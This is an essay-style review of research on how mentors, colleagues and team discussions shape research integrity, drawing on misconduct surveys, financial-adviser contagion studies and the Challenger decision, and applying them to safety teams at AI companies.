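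Survival mentoring is advice meant to help a junior compete or get ahead. LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) reports that it was associated with more misbehaviour in the use of funds and in peer review, and with more fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Much of this advice is harmless, such as which conferences matter or how to reply to a hostile reviewer, but in the same conversation a supervisor may suggest leaving out an experiment that didn't work. In an AI company, a manager might tell a new researcher to finish a safety test before the launch meeting because nobody will read the results afterwards. The manager may be right, but the advice teaches the researcher that the launch date matters more than the result.

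### Why the survey cannot show cause

Competitive labs may produce both survival advice and bad behaviour. Suppose 100 scientists work in competitive labs, where 60 get survival advice and 40% cut corners. Another 100 work in relaxed labs, where 20 get the advice and 20% cut corners. Within each kind of lab, scientists cut corners at the same rate whether or not they get the advice. Across all the labs, however, 28 of the 80 scientists who got advice cut corners (35%), compared with 32 of the 120 who didn't (27%). An analyst who doesn't know which labs are competitive would conclude that the advice is harmful. Adjusting for field helps only partly, because labs within a field differ in how competitive they are.

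Selection effects could explain the favorable findings in the same way. Careful students may choose careful supervisors, or may start conversations about ethics themselves. The survey also relied on scientists to report both their mentoring and their misconduct, and those who had cut corners may prefer to remember that a mentor pushed them into it.

The survey cannot distinguish between several possible explanations for the ethics training result. Courses may teach people to recognise poor data handling in their own work that others would miss in theirs, so they report more of it. Universities may send people on courses because their department has had problems. LabOnline raises the more alarming possibility that lessons on misconduct give people ideas about how to manipulate data.

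Chance may also explain some of the results. If the researchers tested each of the survey's five kinds of mentoring against each of the eight categories of behaviour, they made 40 comparisons per career stage. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant even if mentoring made no difference. However, the early-career results form a sensible pattern, with mentoring on ethics and mentoring on survival linked to behaviour in opposite ways, so it is worth checking whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

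### A larger survey in the Netherlands

Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, asked researchers in all fields at Dutch universities about their conduct over the previous three years. They sent 63,778 emails and received 6,813 complete answers. The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions where they could calculate it.

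Respondents rated how often they engaged in 11 questionable research practices, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). For fabrication and falsification, the researchers used a randomised response method, in which chance partly determines each answer, so no one can tell from an individual answer what that person did. They also measured responsible and survival mentoring, using scales adapted from earlier research.

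| A rise of one standard deviation in | Change in average score for questionable practices | Odds of engaging frequently in at least one, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible mentoring | −0.02 | 1.01 |
| Survival mentoring | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| Publication pressure | +0.10 | 1.22 |
| Belief in scientific norms | −0.12 | 0.88 |

The effects of mentoring are in the same direction as in the American results, but they are tiny. A change of 0.04 in the average across 11 practices equals raising one practice's score by less than half a point on the seven-point scale. Neither kind of mentoring was visibly linked to engaging frequently in a questionable practice, which 51% of respondents admitted to. The estimates for fabrication and falsification were too imprecise to be useful, and those for responsible mentoring were compatible with odds anywhere from 29% lower to 59% higher.

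These figures may understate mentors' influence. Gopalakrishna and colleagues put all the factors into one statistical model, so the figure for mentoring shows its association with conduct among people with similar beliefs and similar pressure to publish. If good mentors improve conduct mainly by strengthening those beliefs, most of the improvement will appear in the figure for beliefs and little in the figure for mentoring. Adding the two effects together could overstate mentors' influence, though, because people may have held the beliefs before they met their mentors.

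Mentoring looked more useful when the researchers asked about good practices. *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* (2022), a companion paper from the same survey, found that respondents with more mentoring reported more responsible practices, such as registering study plans in advance and keeping a full record of research decisions. Mentors may find it easier to teach a good habit than to stop a bad one. A junior researcher can learn to keep a decision log by being shown one, but may leave out a study's flaws because of pressures the mentor can't change.

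In the survey, about 15% of respondents to whom the question applied, and 17% of associate and full professors, said they frequently gave junior colleagues too little supervision or mentoring. In *Researchers' perceptions of research misbehaviours*, researchers in Amsterdam rated insufficient supervision among the misbehaviours with the greatest overall impact across fields.

### Supervision in cases of misconduct

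Case files show what supervisors did in more detail than a questionnaire can. For *Mentoring and Research Misconduct* (2008), Wright, Titus and Cornelison read the files of trainees whom US investigators had found guilty of misconduct in federally funded health research. They checked whether mentors had reviewed the trainee's source data, taught specific research standards and kept stress to a minimum, as they thought mentors should.

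Nearly three in four mentors had not looked at the trainee's original data, and two in three had set no research standards. Mentors who neglected one of these duties tended to neglect the other. More than half of the trainees mentioned stress when they confessed, but the files contained no convincing evidence that mentors had caused it.

*Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* (Brainard, 2008) describes a review of 45 trainees, 33 of them postdocs, whose cases the authorities closed between 1990 and 2004. The reviewers were surprised by how often data or whole laboratory notebooks were missing, even in the labs of famous scientists. They were also surprised to find no agreed standard that lab directors should regularly look at trainees' raw data.

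The study had no comparison group of honest trainees, as its authors acknowledged. If three-quarters of all mentors never look at raw data, the mentors of cheats were no worse than other mentors. Investigators wrote the files to establish guilt, and may not have recorded every time a supervisor looked at a notebook. The files do show that many trainees could invent data without anyone nearby being in a position to notice.

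Michael Kalichman, a specialist in research ethics education, similarly suggested asking how a laboratory makes misconduct possible instead of why a particular person commits it. For *Survey study of research integrity officers' perceptions of research practices* (2020), he asked the officials who handle misconduct allegations at 62 leading North American universities to describe their most recent proven case. Twenty-four gave usable answers.

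| Statement about the most recent case | Officers who agreed |
|---|---|
| People were open with each other about their work | 4 of 21 |
| People felt able to speak up if something seemed wrong | 4 of 17 |
| The group leader managed people well | 5 of 21 |
| The offender had received adequate mentoring in responsible conduct | 8 of 20 |
| Records were good enough for others to reconstruct the work | 9 of 22 |
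| The offender had taken a face-to-face course in responsible conduct | 9 of 14 |

More of these officers could confirm that the offender had taken a course than that the offender had been mentored. But nine others didn't remember whether the person had taken a face-to-face course, and the sample is very small. Officers who have just dealt with a scandal are also likely to remember the laboratory as badly run. Two-thirds rated the laboratory's practices as worse than those of groups without such cases, but they had investigated only the groups with cases.

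Brainard quotes two skeptics of closer supervision, Ned Feder and Walter Stewart, former NIH scientists who had campaigned against misconduct. They argued that junior researchers can see the rewards their leaders earn through "calculated, cautious dishonesty", and that better tutoring would not fix this. If they are right, telling senior staff to spend more time with juniors could spread bad habits faster. The US National Academies have called mentoring a "replicative phenomenon" because trainees may treat their own trainees the way their mentors treated them.

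### Do juniors copy their supervisors?

Surveys and case files provide little evidence on whether juniors imitate what they see. Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand (2023) tested this in *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* by examining published papers rather than relying on anyone's memory. They matched 211 PhD candidates at four Dutch university medical centres with their main supervisors and collected 2,062 of their publications. For the supervisors, they used only papers the candidate had not co-written.

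Software searched each paper for a statement that the data were public, and two reviewers then checked whether the data were there. They confirmed only 100 of the 179 papers the software flagged. Candidates whose supervisors had shared data at least once had 4.6 times the odds of sharing their own. For example, if 3% of candidates' papers came with data when the supervisor had never shared any, about 12% would when the supervisor had.

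The pattern was weaker for open access publishing, which makes papers free for anyone to read. Candidates had twice the odds of publishing open access if their supervisor did so more often than the national average, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for institution. Dutch universities and funders have made open access the default, which leaves less room for a supervisor's example to matter. At an AI company, a supervisor's example may likewise matter less for practices the release system already enforces.

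The result for data sharing is the strongest evidence in this section that example matters, but it has weaknesses. Only 34 of the candidates' papers had confirmed open data, so the estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1.9 to 11.4. Data are easier to share in some subfields, such as genetics, than in clinical research, and a supervisor and candidate usually work in the same subfield. Supervisors who co-wrote their candidates' papers may also have uploaded the data themselves. Haven and colleagues say their design can't show who taught whom, and that influence may run in both directions.

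Brohmer and Hoffmann (2025), in *The struggle to make transparency mainstream*, found less evidence that supervisors influence students. They checked whether 379 studies from 91 psychology dissertations at two departments in German-speaking countries had public data, had public materials and were registered in advance. They then asked the former students how strongly their supervisors, colleagues and departments had encouraged these practices. The answers covered 59 dissertations. A supervisor's encouragement did not directly predict what students did. Students used the practices more if they had thought them important and feasible with the time and resources they had.

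An exploratory analysis suggested that supervisors might have an indirect effect. Students whose supervisors encouraged open science found it more feasible, and those who found it feasible did more of it. This finding is tentative and needs further study because the sample was small and participants were recalling events from years earlier.

Haven's team recorded what supervisors did, while Brohmer and Hoffmann asked students what they remembered supervisors encouraging. The results don't establish that example works and encouragement doesn't, because the studies also differ in country, field and size, and nobody has compared the two approaches directly. If encouragement works by making a practice feel feasible, mentors would help more by freeing up time for juniors to do red-teaming than by praising it.

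Behaving well without talking about it may not be enough either. *Leading by example*, a discussion of supervisors as role models, draws on ethical leadership research that distinguishes a moral person from a moral manager. A moral manager also talks about standards and reinforces them with rewards and sanctions. For instance, a supervisor who delays a release because of a bad test result sets an example only if others know the reason for the delay.

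### Learning from a bad example

Some juniors see a supervisor behave badly and resolve to do the opposite. In the Swiss interviews by Satalkar and Shaw, one researcher had raised concerns about her supervisor's misconduct. She taught herself about research integrity from online forums and other people's accounts, and said she would have gone the same way as her supervisor if he had been her only influence. Another researcher had worked for a clinician who lost his job after a fraud led to a retraction. The researcher called this a strong lesson that had scared him.

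A third researcher had gone along with a group leader's rules abroad, to some extent, to advance his career. He followed his own standards only after returning to Switzerland with his own budget and staff, and he admitted that the money had helped his integrity a great deal. His story suggests that a junior who appears to have absorbed a supervisor's bad habits may be waiting until it is safe to drop them, and the same could be true of good habits.

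These three cases show that a bad supervisor does not always produce a bad researcher, but they can't show how often juniors resist, because the participants had volunteered to talk about integrity. People who adopted a supervisor's shortcuts and came to think of them as normal would have had little reason to volunteer, and might have had nothing to report.

The woman who turned to online forums had nobody suitable to ask at work. A company can make that less likely by giving each junior a second mentor who neither works on the same project nor influences their promotion. No study here tested this, but it requires few resources and gives a junior someone to approach when the problem is the first mentor.

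### How AI practitioners learn at work

Research on AI companies has mainly looked at responsible AI, and it describes learning that is less orderly than in a doctorate. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from four technology companies and 24 people who had created training or learning materials for practitioners. The participants came from 16 organisations.

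Most had learned about the subject at work. Some had to take a course, but many searched for material themselves in company archives, research papers, books and social media, and one said they were entirely self-taught. They worried about whether the material was reliable, and what they found depended on whom they followed online and which search terms they used. One educator suspected that a newcomer searching the company's resources might not know whether to look under "responsible AI", "fairness" or "human-centered ML".

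Participants also learned from colleagues, through casual conversations, team chats and reading groups. Several became informal teachers while still learning, because they knew slightly more than those around them. One said everybody had started turning to them. This resembles the disjunctive socialisation that Van Maanen and Schein described, in which a newcomer has no predecessor to copy.

Relying on senior colleagues could cause problems. One educator mentioned the difficulty of having a team lead who "just shuts everyone down". Another said engineers learn a lot from colleagues who have been there for decades, but responsible AI depends on values, and colleagues' values differ. Madaio and colleagues add that people who learn only from mentors who share their values may reproduce the status quo.

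Many participants wanted to learn how to raise a concern with their manager, but educators struggled to teach it. Practitioners didn't know how to begin the conversation or how to justify the work to people who wanted a business case. A course can suggest wording, but learners also need to know how their manager reacts to bad news. A colleague who has worked with the manager for two years is much more likely to know that.

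All the practitioners already had some experience with responsible AI, so their colleagues probably search and ask less. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, recruited partly through their own networks. The interviews show how people interested in responsible AI learn and what obstructs them, but not how common each way of learning is.

Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) followed this up in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, using workshops with 21 responsible AI educators in industry. They found that people learn from each other mainly while doing the work, for example when they think through a system's possible effects or work out together what a principle requires in practice. Existing approaches to teaching responsible AI were considerably different. One reason, according to the educators in the earlier interviews, was that companies wanted training that large numbers of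 employees could finish quickly, while many educators preferred to teach small groups live.

A team lead can teach safety norms without designing a course. When senior staff meet to argue about whether a worrying test result should delay a release, they can invite the newest team member to listen. The meeting takes an hour of that person's time and shows them what counts as evidence, who gets to object and how the others treat the objector.

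### Mentored safety programmes

People who want to move into AI safety research can also join a mentored programme. The best known is MATS, which places participants with experienced researchers for a few months. Some AI companies run similar fellowships. These programmes are the closest thing the field has to an apprenticeship, and their organisers tend to measure success by participants' careers and output. MATS publicises how many alumni work in AI safety, the papers they have written and the organisations they have started. Anthropic has reported how many of its fellows produced papers and how many it later hired.

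None of those measures covers safety conduct. An alumnus can join a safety team and publish often without attacking their own system or telling a manager about a dangerous result. A high rate of employment in safety is also partly a selection effect, because people who already want such jobs apply to these programmes.

A programme could learn more by surveying both its alumni and the applicants who narrowly missed a place. A year later, both groups could answer the same questions, such as whether they had seen a problem that worried them, whom they told and what happened next. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be fairly similar, so selection alone would be unlikely to explain a large difference between them. The comparison would still depend on self-reports, and a programme with 50 places a year would need several years of data.

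Short programmes can also encourage survival mentoring. A fellow who has three months to produce a paper, and whose mentor may decide whether they get a reference or a job, has good reason to ask how to get noticed. Mentors should answer, but the American and Dutch surveys are a reason to discuss research standards in the same conversation, so that fellows don't only receive advice about getting ahead.

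### Asking an AI system first

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. It published the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Staff said they now went first to Claude, the company's AI model, with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some said this left them fewer opportunities for mentoring. One senior engineer regretted that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster.

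These are impressions from one company whose staff know the tool unusually well, and the study did not examine safety norms. For technical questions, asking a model instead of a mentor may well be a good choice. A junior who doesn't understand an error message loses little by doing so, and may ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a person.

Questions about conduct are different because asking a colleague also spreads information within the team. Suppose a researcher asks a colleague whether an odd test result is worth reporting. The colleague now knows about the result and may have seen something similar. The researcher sees whether the colleague is interested or irritated, and learns something about what others on the team expect. An AI system might give excellent advice on the same question, including the right reporting channel, but nobody else on the team would know that the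 researcher had been worried.

A team can protect these conversations without discouraging use of the tools. Mentors used to hear about problems when juniors came to them for help with something else. If that happens less, mentors need to meet with juniors regularly and ask directly whether anything in the past week's results looked strange.

### What a mentor should do

The advice to "be a good role model" is too vague for a busy senior researcher to schedule. Mentors may also lack good role models of their own. In a 2003 survey that Brainard cites, only a third of 2,000 laboratory directors said a mentor had prepared them very well for running a lab. Specific tasks are easier for mentors to learn, and a manager can check whether mentors do them.

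A mentor can show juniors how to raise a doubt by raising one about their own work. At a team meeting, they might say that last week's refusal rate looks too good and ask someone to try to prove it wrong. When they report a concern to a manager, they can let the junior read the message first and, if confidentiality allows, explain later what came of it. Colleagues seldom see this done, and seeing it helps with the problem Madaio's participants described of not knowing how to start.

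There is only indirect evidence that juniors are more likely to raise doubts after watching a mentor do so. In Kalichman's survey, only 4 of 17 officers thought that people in the offender's group had felt able to speak up, and Haven's study suggests that juniors may adopt practices their supervisors use. A mentor with a secure job may make speaking up look safer than it is for someone on a temporary contract. If the junior would face risks that the mentor doesn't, the mentor should admit this and offer to raise the matter for them.

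**Reviewing raw results together.** In a team that trains language models, a mentor and a junior researcher can read the model's actual answers together, as well as the summary score. Suppose an automatic grader reports that a model gave dangerous help in only 1% of tests, but one in twenty of the answers it marked safe is actually dangerous. If the mentor and junior read 20 randomly chosen answers that were marked safe, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one such mistake. With 60 answers, the chance is about 95%. The junior also learns which answers the mentor stops to reread, which a manual can't teach.

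The review of misconduct cases supports this habit most directly, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that checking prevents fraud. The cell biologist Frederick Grinnell, whom Brainard interviewed, thought systematic spot checks would be expensive and unnecessary. He regularly discussed data with the five people in his lab and looked in their notebooks when he needed something, so anyone inventing results would have had to keep up a constantly changing story. His approach may suit a team of five, but a manager with 20 reports will need to delegate the reading or schedule it. Either way, the mentor should treat the reading as joint work, because a junior who experiences it as an inspection may start to hide the strange results that the mentor most needs to see.

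**Explaining a decision not to publish.** Juniors can copy a supervisor who shares data because they can see the data, but a withheld paper gives them nothing to copy, so they will learn from the decision only if the supervisor explains it. No study described here tested whether such explanations work. The role-modelling research is also about openness, and a junior who has learned from a good academic supervisor to share everything will need a persuasive reason to make an exception.

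Mentors can also teach the wrong lesson if they don't explain why the team withheld a result. In the Dutch survey, the most common questionable practice was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication, which 17.5% of researchers to whom it applied said they did frequently. A junior who hears only that "we decided not to publish that one" can't tell whether the result was dangerous, disappointing or commercially valuable. The mentor should explain what harm publication might cause, which parts the team could still release, and what would change the decision. If the mentor can't name a harm, the junior can reasonably wonder whether safety was the reason.

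## Using colleagues and team discussions

When a mentor raises a doubt, a junior researcher also sees whether colleagues join in or ignore it. The best evidence that colleagues change each other's conduct comes from finance. For team discussions, the best evidence is from university laboratories, and it mostly concerns how people saw their lab rather than what they did differently.

### How speaking up spreads

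Some decisions depend on how many other people have already made them. Few workers want to be one of only three people on strike, and few people want to be the first to walk out of a boring lecture. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Once that many have acted, the person thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks.

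A hypothetical team of ten is discussing a worrying test result two days before a release. Each member has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Two people have now spoken, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins in, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

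Now suppose the second person's contract is up for renewal, and her threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first person speaks, but everyone else is waiting to hear from at least two people, so nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two teams. Yet an onlooker would probably think that the first team cared about safety and that the second had only one person who was worried. Granovetter used a similar example, with 100 potential rioters, to warn against inferring what individuals want from what their group does.

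The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of the team whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the share that has spoken by round t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when r = F(r). After the first person speaks, r is 10%. In the first team, 20% of members have a threshold of 10% or less, so a second person speaks. In the second team, only 10% do, so no one else speaks.

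Strong feelings don't guarantee that anyone will speak. If all ten members have a threshold of 1, each will speak once one other person has, but nobody will start. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes such a group as waiting in frustration for someone to throw the first rock, while a group with much weaker average interest mobilises completely.

In this model, one more person speaking up may be enough to restart a stalled discussion. If the manager of the second team adds her own doubts about the test result, two people will have spoken, which is enough for both colleagues with a threshold of 2 to join in, and everyone else then follows. An outspoken team can also be fragile. If the member of the first team with a threshold of 3 takes another job, only three people will speak.

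Granovetter did not try to explain where thresholds come from. Real people also care who has spoken, as well as how many, and they can only respond to what they see, which excludes most confidential reports. If a manager acts when the first person raises a concern, it hardly matters that the others stayed silent. The number of people who speak up matters most when the manager is inclined to dismiss whoever speaks first.

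### Misconduct among financial advisers

Careless people may seek out careless colleagues, so similar behaviour within a team does not show that its members influence each other. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, avoided this selection effect by studying mergers of US financial advisory firms, because advisers seldom choose the colleagues a merger brings into their office.

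Suppose a firm with offices in Atlanta and Boston buys another firm with offices in the same cities. The newcomers in Atlanta have a record of misconduct, but those in Boston don't. If the buyer's own advisers in Atlanta then commit more misconduct than its advisers in Boston, the firm's pay scheme and general rules can't explain the difference, because they apply in both offices. Dimmock and colleagues made this comparison across many mergers. They measured the newcomers' misconduct before the merger, when the existing advisers couldn't yet have influenced it, and the existing advisers' misconduct afterward.

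Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. The absolute risk was still low. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) found in an earlier version of the paper, covering 483 mergers, that 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger. If 18 in every 1,000 would have done so anyway, a 37% rise brings the number to about 25. Dimmock and Gerken estimate in a summary for managers, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (2018), that each case leads to another 0.59 cases through colleagues' influence. They also say that bad behaviour appears easier to learn than good.

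In the 2015 version, the researchers simulated assigning advisers to branches at random 5,000 times and never got an effect as large as the real one. The effect also hardly changed when they left out everyone qualified as a sales supervisor, which suggests that colleagues influenced each other directly. The effect seemed stronger among people of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the evidence for this was weaker.

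Supervisors still matter in this industry. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, estimate that differences between supervisors explain at least as much of the variation in branch misconduct as differences between firms. A branch can have both a bad supervisor and bad colleagues.

The lesson for research teams is that people may come to behave more like their colleagues even when they did not choose them. The 37% figure probably does not apply to research teams, though. Dimmock and colleagues point out that advisers can absorb the norms of their branch, but can also learn from each other how profitable misconduct is and how to avoid getting caught. Researchers do not need to be taught how to skip a safety test, and skipping one saves them time rather than earning them a commission. The study also measured what advisers did to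 their customers, not whether colleagues reported it, and someone who does not follow a bad example may still keep quiet about it.

A manager about to merge two AI teams can reasonably take the finding as a warning. She could first compare how each team handled its last few failed tests. If one team fixed the problems and the other explained them away, she should not expect the careful team to set the standard just because its habits are better. The 2015 version also found some sign that larger branches influenced smaller ones more than the reverse, so a few careful people joining a large careless group may need extra support.

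### Ethics discussions inside university labs

If colleagues pick up habits from each other without meaning to, a team might also improve its habits by discussing them. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics* (2020), Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues tested this idea in 34 science and engineering labs, with 184 members in total, at two research institutions in California. They randomly assigned each lab either to hold discussions and fill in surveys or to fill in surveys only.

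The labs in the first group had a 90-minute session on data management and, two weeks later, an hour-long session on who should be an author on a paper. The trainers asked people to talk about one of the lab's own projects instead of telling them what was ethical. A graduate student from the lab helped run the session so that the head of the lab would not dominate it. The trainers also demonstrated the Open Science Framework, the website where Cenci's Brazilian students had posted almost nothing.

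About four and a half months later, members of these labs were more likely than members of the other labs to say that lab discussions had changed their views on ethics. They also rated the discussions as more respectful and ethics as more relevant to their work. Judging by the comparison with the other labs, the sessions raised the odds that members knew of an authorship policy in their lab about eightfold. But the sessions had no detectable effect on whether members knew of a data management policy, even though the longer session was about data. Plemmons and colleagues suggest that scientists may think they already know how to handle data. An engineer who has tested software for ten years may likewise think they already know what a session on testing would teach.

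Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, tried a shorter version at the University of Illinois. Each lab held one discussion of about 90 minutes on how it managed data. The facilitator, who was not an expert in data management, explained the idea for 15 minutes and then mostly left the lab to talk. Nineteen labs with 107 members took part, and 79 people answered surveys both before the discussion and about four months after it.

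| What the survey measured | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Relevance of ethics discussions to one's work | 1.02 |
| Respectful and open discussion in the lab | 1.07 |
| Frequency of disagreement in the lab | −1.45 |
| Understanding of the reasons for a data management plan | 1.57 |
| Importance of keeping materials that others need to repeat the work | 1.05 |
| Knowing how the plan works in practice and feeling bound by it | 1.15 |

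These effects are very large. An effect of 1.02 would put the average participant above about 85% of people who had not had the discussion, and all six effects are larger than 0.78, the average gain in knowledge that Watts and colleagues calculated for ethics courses. The last effect is the least certain. The researchers gave it an 87% probability of being above zero, because they could put those questions only to people who knew their lab had a plan.

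The follow-up wasn't randomised, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without the discussion by using the control labs from the 2020 trial. Those labs were at other institutions and had answered their surveys at least four years earlier. The estimates are right only if the Illinois labs would otherwise have changed in the same way as the control labs. The results for the first five scales are more believable because they closely match those of the randomised trial, but the follow-up still doesn't count as a second experiment.

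The university invited 968 lab heads, but only 51 (5%) showed interest, and only 2% of the invited labs completed the study. In the 2020 trial, which offered each lab a $1,000 travel grant, 16% of the lab heads invited at the main university were interested and 7% of labs finished. Plemmons and colleagues argue that labs like these are the most likely to join a voluntary programme, so the results are still useful to a university that offers one. The results are less useful to an AI company that makes every team attend, since a team lead who resents the meeting can easily spoil it.

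The fall in disagreement is hard to interpret. The researchers see it as a sign of a more constructive climate, and it may be one if, for example, a lab has agreed where to store its files. But a team whose members have stopped objecting would get the same score. The manager of a team that tests dangerous systems should find out what people have stopped disagreeing about before treating such a result as good news.

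Both studies measured perceptions. The follow-up's closest thing to a record of what labs did was the written data management plans that the researchers collected before and after the discussion. Of the twelve labs that supplied documents both times, nine had changed nothing, two had made small additions, and one had a lab head who replaced a fairly standard plan with an overview of "how I see the world in my lab".

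This doesn't prove that practice stayed the same. Nine people from the labs gave interviews 13 to 20 months after the discussion. One lab head said that instead of writing a plan, the lab had set up spreadsheets that people filled in whenever they ran an experiment. A graduate student said the old plan had not been bad, but "we didn't really all agree that we needed to follow it". After talking about it, they decided that following it mattered and was not very hard. The student was describing a rule that became a norm. However, only 16% of the people invited agreed to an interview, and they may have been the ones who liked the discussion most.

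### Making discussions regular

Plemmons and colleagues expect the benefits of a single discussion to fade if a lab doesn't keep talking, and new members will have missed it. Evans and van der Steen (2026), in *Research integrity in practice*, studied a Dutch team working on dementia and the end of life. Its members discussed invented dilemmas about research integrity every two weeks for two years and monthly after that. They took the dilemmas from a card game developed at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Each meeting lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and a volunteer picked the next dilemma.

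Halfway through the programme, nine doctoral students and postdocs wrote short essays about their experience, and eight let the researchers analyse them. The eight wrote most often and most warmly about the meetings. Because the cases were invented, a student could talk about a supervisor's abuse of power with supervisors in the room, and nobody had to take it personally. One writer said the meetings were a way to practise difficult conversations.

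The team had also organised a two-day course on research integrity. Only three of the eight writers mentioned it, and none described learning anything new from it. This is weak evidence against courses, because four of the writers had not attended and the pandemic had forced the teachers to move the course online.

Only one person, a student, described a specific change in practice. The student's project had cut the number of interviews, partly to spare participants and avoid collecting data nobody would use. Others wrote that their decisions or methods had improved but gave no examples.

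The essays are also a biased source. Van der Steen led the programme, and the writers were members of her team or worked under one of its supervisors. She brought in Evans, who had not been involved, partly to balance her belief in the programme's value, but Evans could analyse only what people had been willing to write. Some writers were critical even so. Although one thought the flat hierarchy of Dutch universities let juniors speak freely, another wrote that people whose right to live in the country depends on an insecure job may hesitate to ask critical questions. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it.

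An AI team could copy the meetings without using much staff time. A team of ten that meets for half an hour a fortnight would spend about 130 staff hours a year. The lead should attend, as senior researchers did in the Dutch team. Invented cases are a sensible way to start, but they can become a comfortable substitute for real ones, so the team could end each meeting by asking whether anything similar has happened in its own work.

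### Keeping daily work close to the rules

A discussion may convince a team that a rule is worth following, but people still have to work out what it requires in a particular situation. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) reports a six-year study of the introduction of a system for managing environmental, health and safety hazards. Under such a system, the organisation sets and enforces its own standards to meet its legal duties. The study found that a gap kept opening between the rules and the work, because the work produced situations that the rule-makers had not foreseen.

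Front-line managers could not close this gap permanently, but some kept it small. Huising and Silbey call their approach relational regulation and identify four practices. The managers talked openly about the gap, asked questions beyond their official role, combined the different accounts people gave them, and then negotiated workable arrangements. Huising and Silbey conclude that compliance depended more on understanding how people's work fitted together than on the management system itself.

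Suppose an AI company requires a day of red-teaming before any model leaves a team. An engineer fixes a typing error in the model's instructions, and the rule requires another day of tests. If the safety coordinator insists on this, people will learn to describe changes as something else to avoid the tests. If she asks how the team has been handling small fixes, she may find that everyone defines "small" differently. She and the team could then agree on which changes need only a short set of tests, and write this down where other teams can see it.

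Scientists can be difficult to govern in this way. In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey give three reasons why academic labs often escape safety rules: professors have high status, outsiders can't easily understand the work, and a university's policies are only loosely connected to what people do. All three probably apply to senior researchers in AI companies, who may also have offers from competitors. *Co-opting regulation*, which draws on 17 months of observation in a bioscience laboratory, describes how professionals use their judgement to reconcile safety regulations with their expert practices. A coordinator who doesn't understand those practices will struggle to tell whether someone has adapted a rule for a good reason or for convenience.

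Teams that comply equally well with safety rules can also hold different norms. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019) compared a biology and a chemistry department with similar hazards and similar amounts of dangerous waste. Both departments eventually complied with the law, but the chemists came to treat safety as part of doing science, while the biologists treated it as part of the setting in which they did science. Silbey attributes the difference to how safety administrators adapted to each department's culture. The chemists might keep their habits longer if the administrators left, but the comparison did not test this.

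### How engineers get used to warning signs

Practical arrangements can go wrong when each becomes the starting point for the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

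Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They investigated, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with similar damage, it looked normal. When the damage was worse, they did more analysis and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

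In Granovetter's model, people in the stalled team are worried and are waiting for others to speak. On Vaughan's account, many of the engineers had sincerely stopped worrying about damage that would have alarmed them a few years earlier. A manager who encourages people to speak up therefore helps a worried team, but does little for one that sees nothing to report.

The night before the launch fits Vaughan's account less easily. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, argued that this was an exercise of power and that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture. Vaughan argued that the engineers were overruled because their evidence on temperature was incomplete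 by standards that everyone in the discussion shared, including the engineers.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Years of accepting damage made the engineers' case harder to argue, and the managers had the authority to reject it. But the remedies differ: Vaughan's explanation would call for people who can see the team's habits afresh, while Perrow's would call for someone who can stop a launch without the managers' permission. A company that can do both should do so, even while sociologists disagree about which explanation is right.

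It is also a single case, which Vaughan studied because it ended in disaster. Many teams accept odd results that turn out to be harmless, and those cases are rarely studied, so this one can't show how often normalisation leads to harm. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that foam fell off the fuel tank during launches. The investigators compared the two accidents and drew on Vaughan's ideas, but she helped write their report, so it is not independent confirmation.

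An AI team could drift in the same way. Suppose it sets a limit of 1% on dangerous answers in a test. One model scores 1.2%, and the team reasonably blames a faulty grader. The team accepts the next model's 1.4% because it is close to the previous result, and then accepts 1.7% from the one after that. Nobody has made a reckless decision, but the team has accepted a rate well above its own limit. It can guard against this by comparing every model with the original limit rather than the last release. It could also ask someone from another team to review its past exceptions once or twice a year, since a newcomer is more likely to find them strange.

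### Advocates inside AI companies

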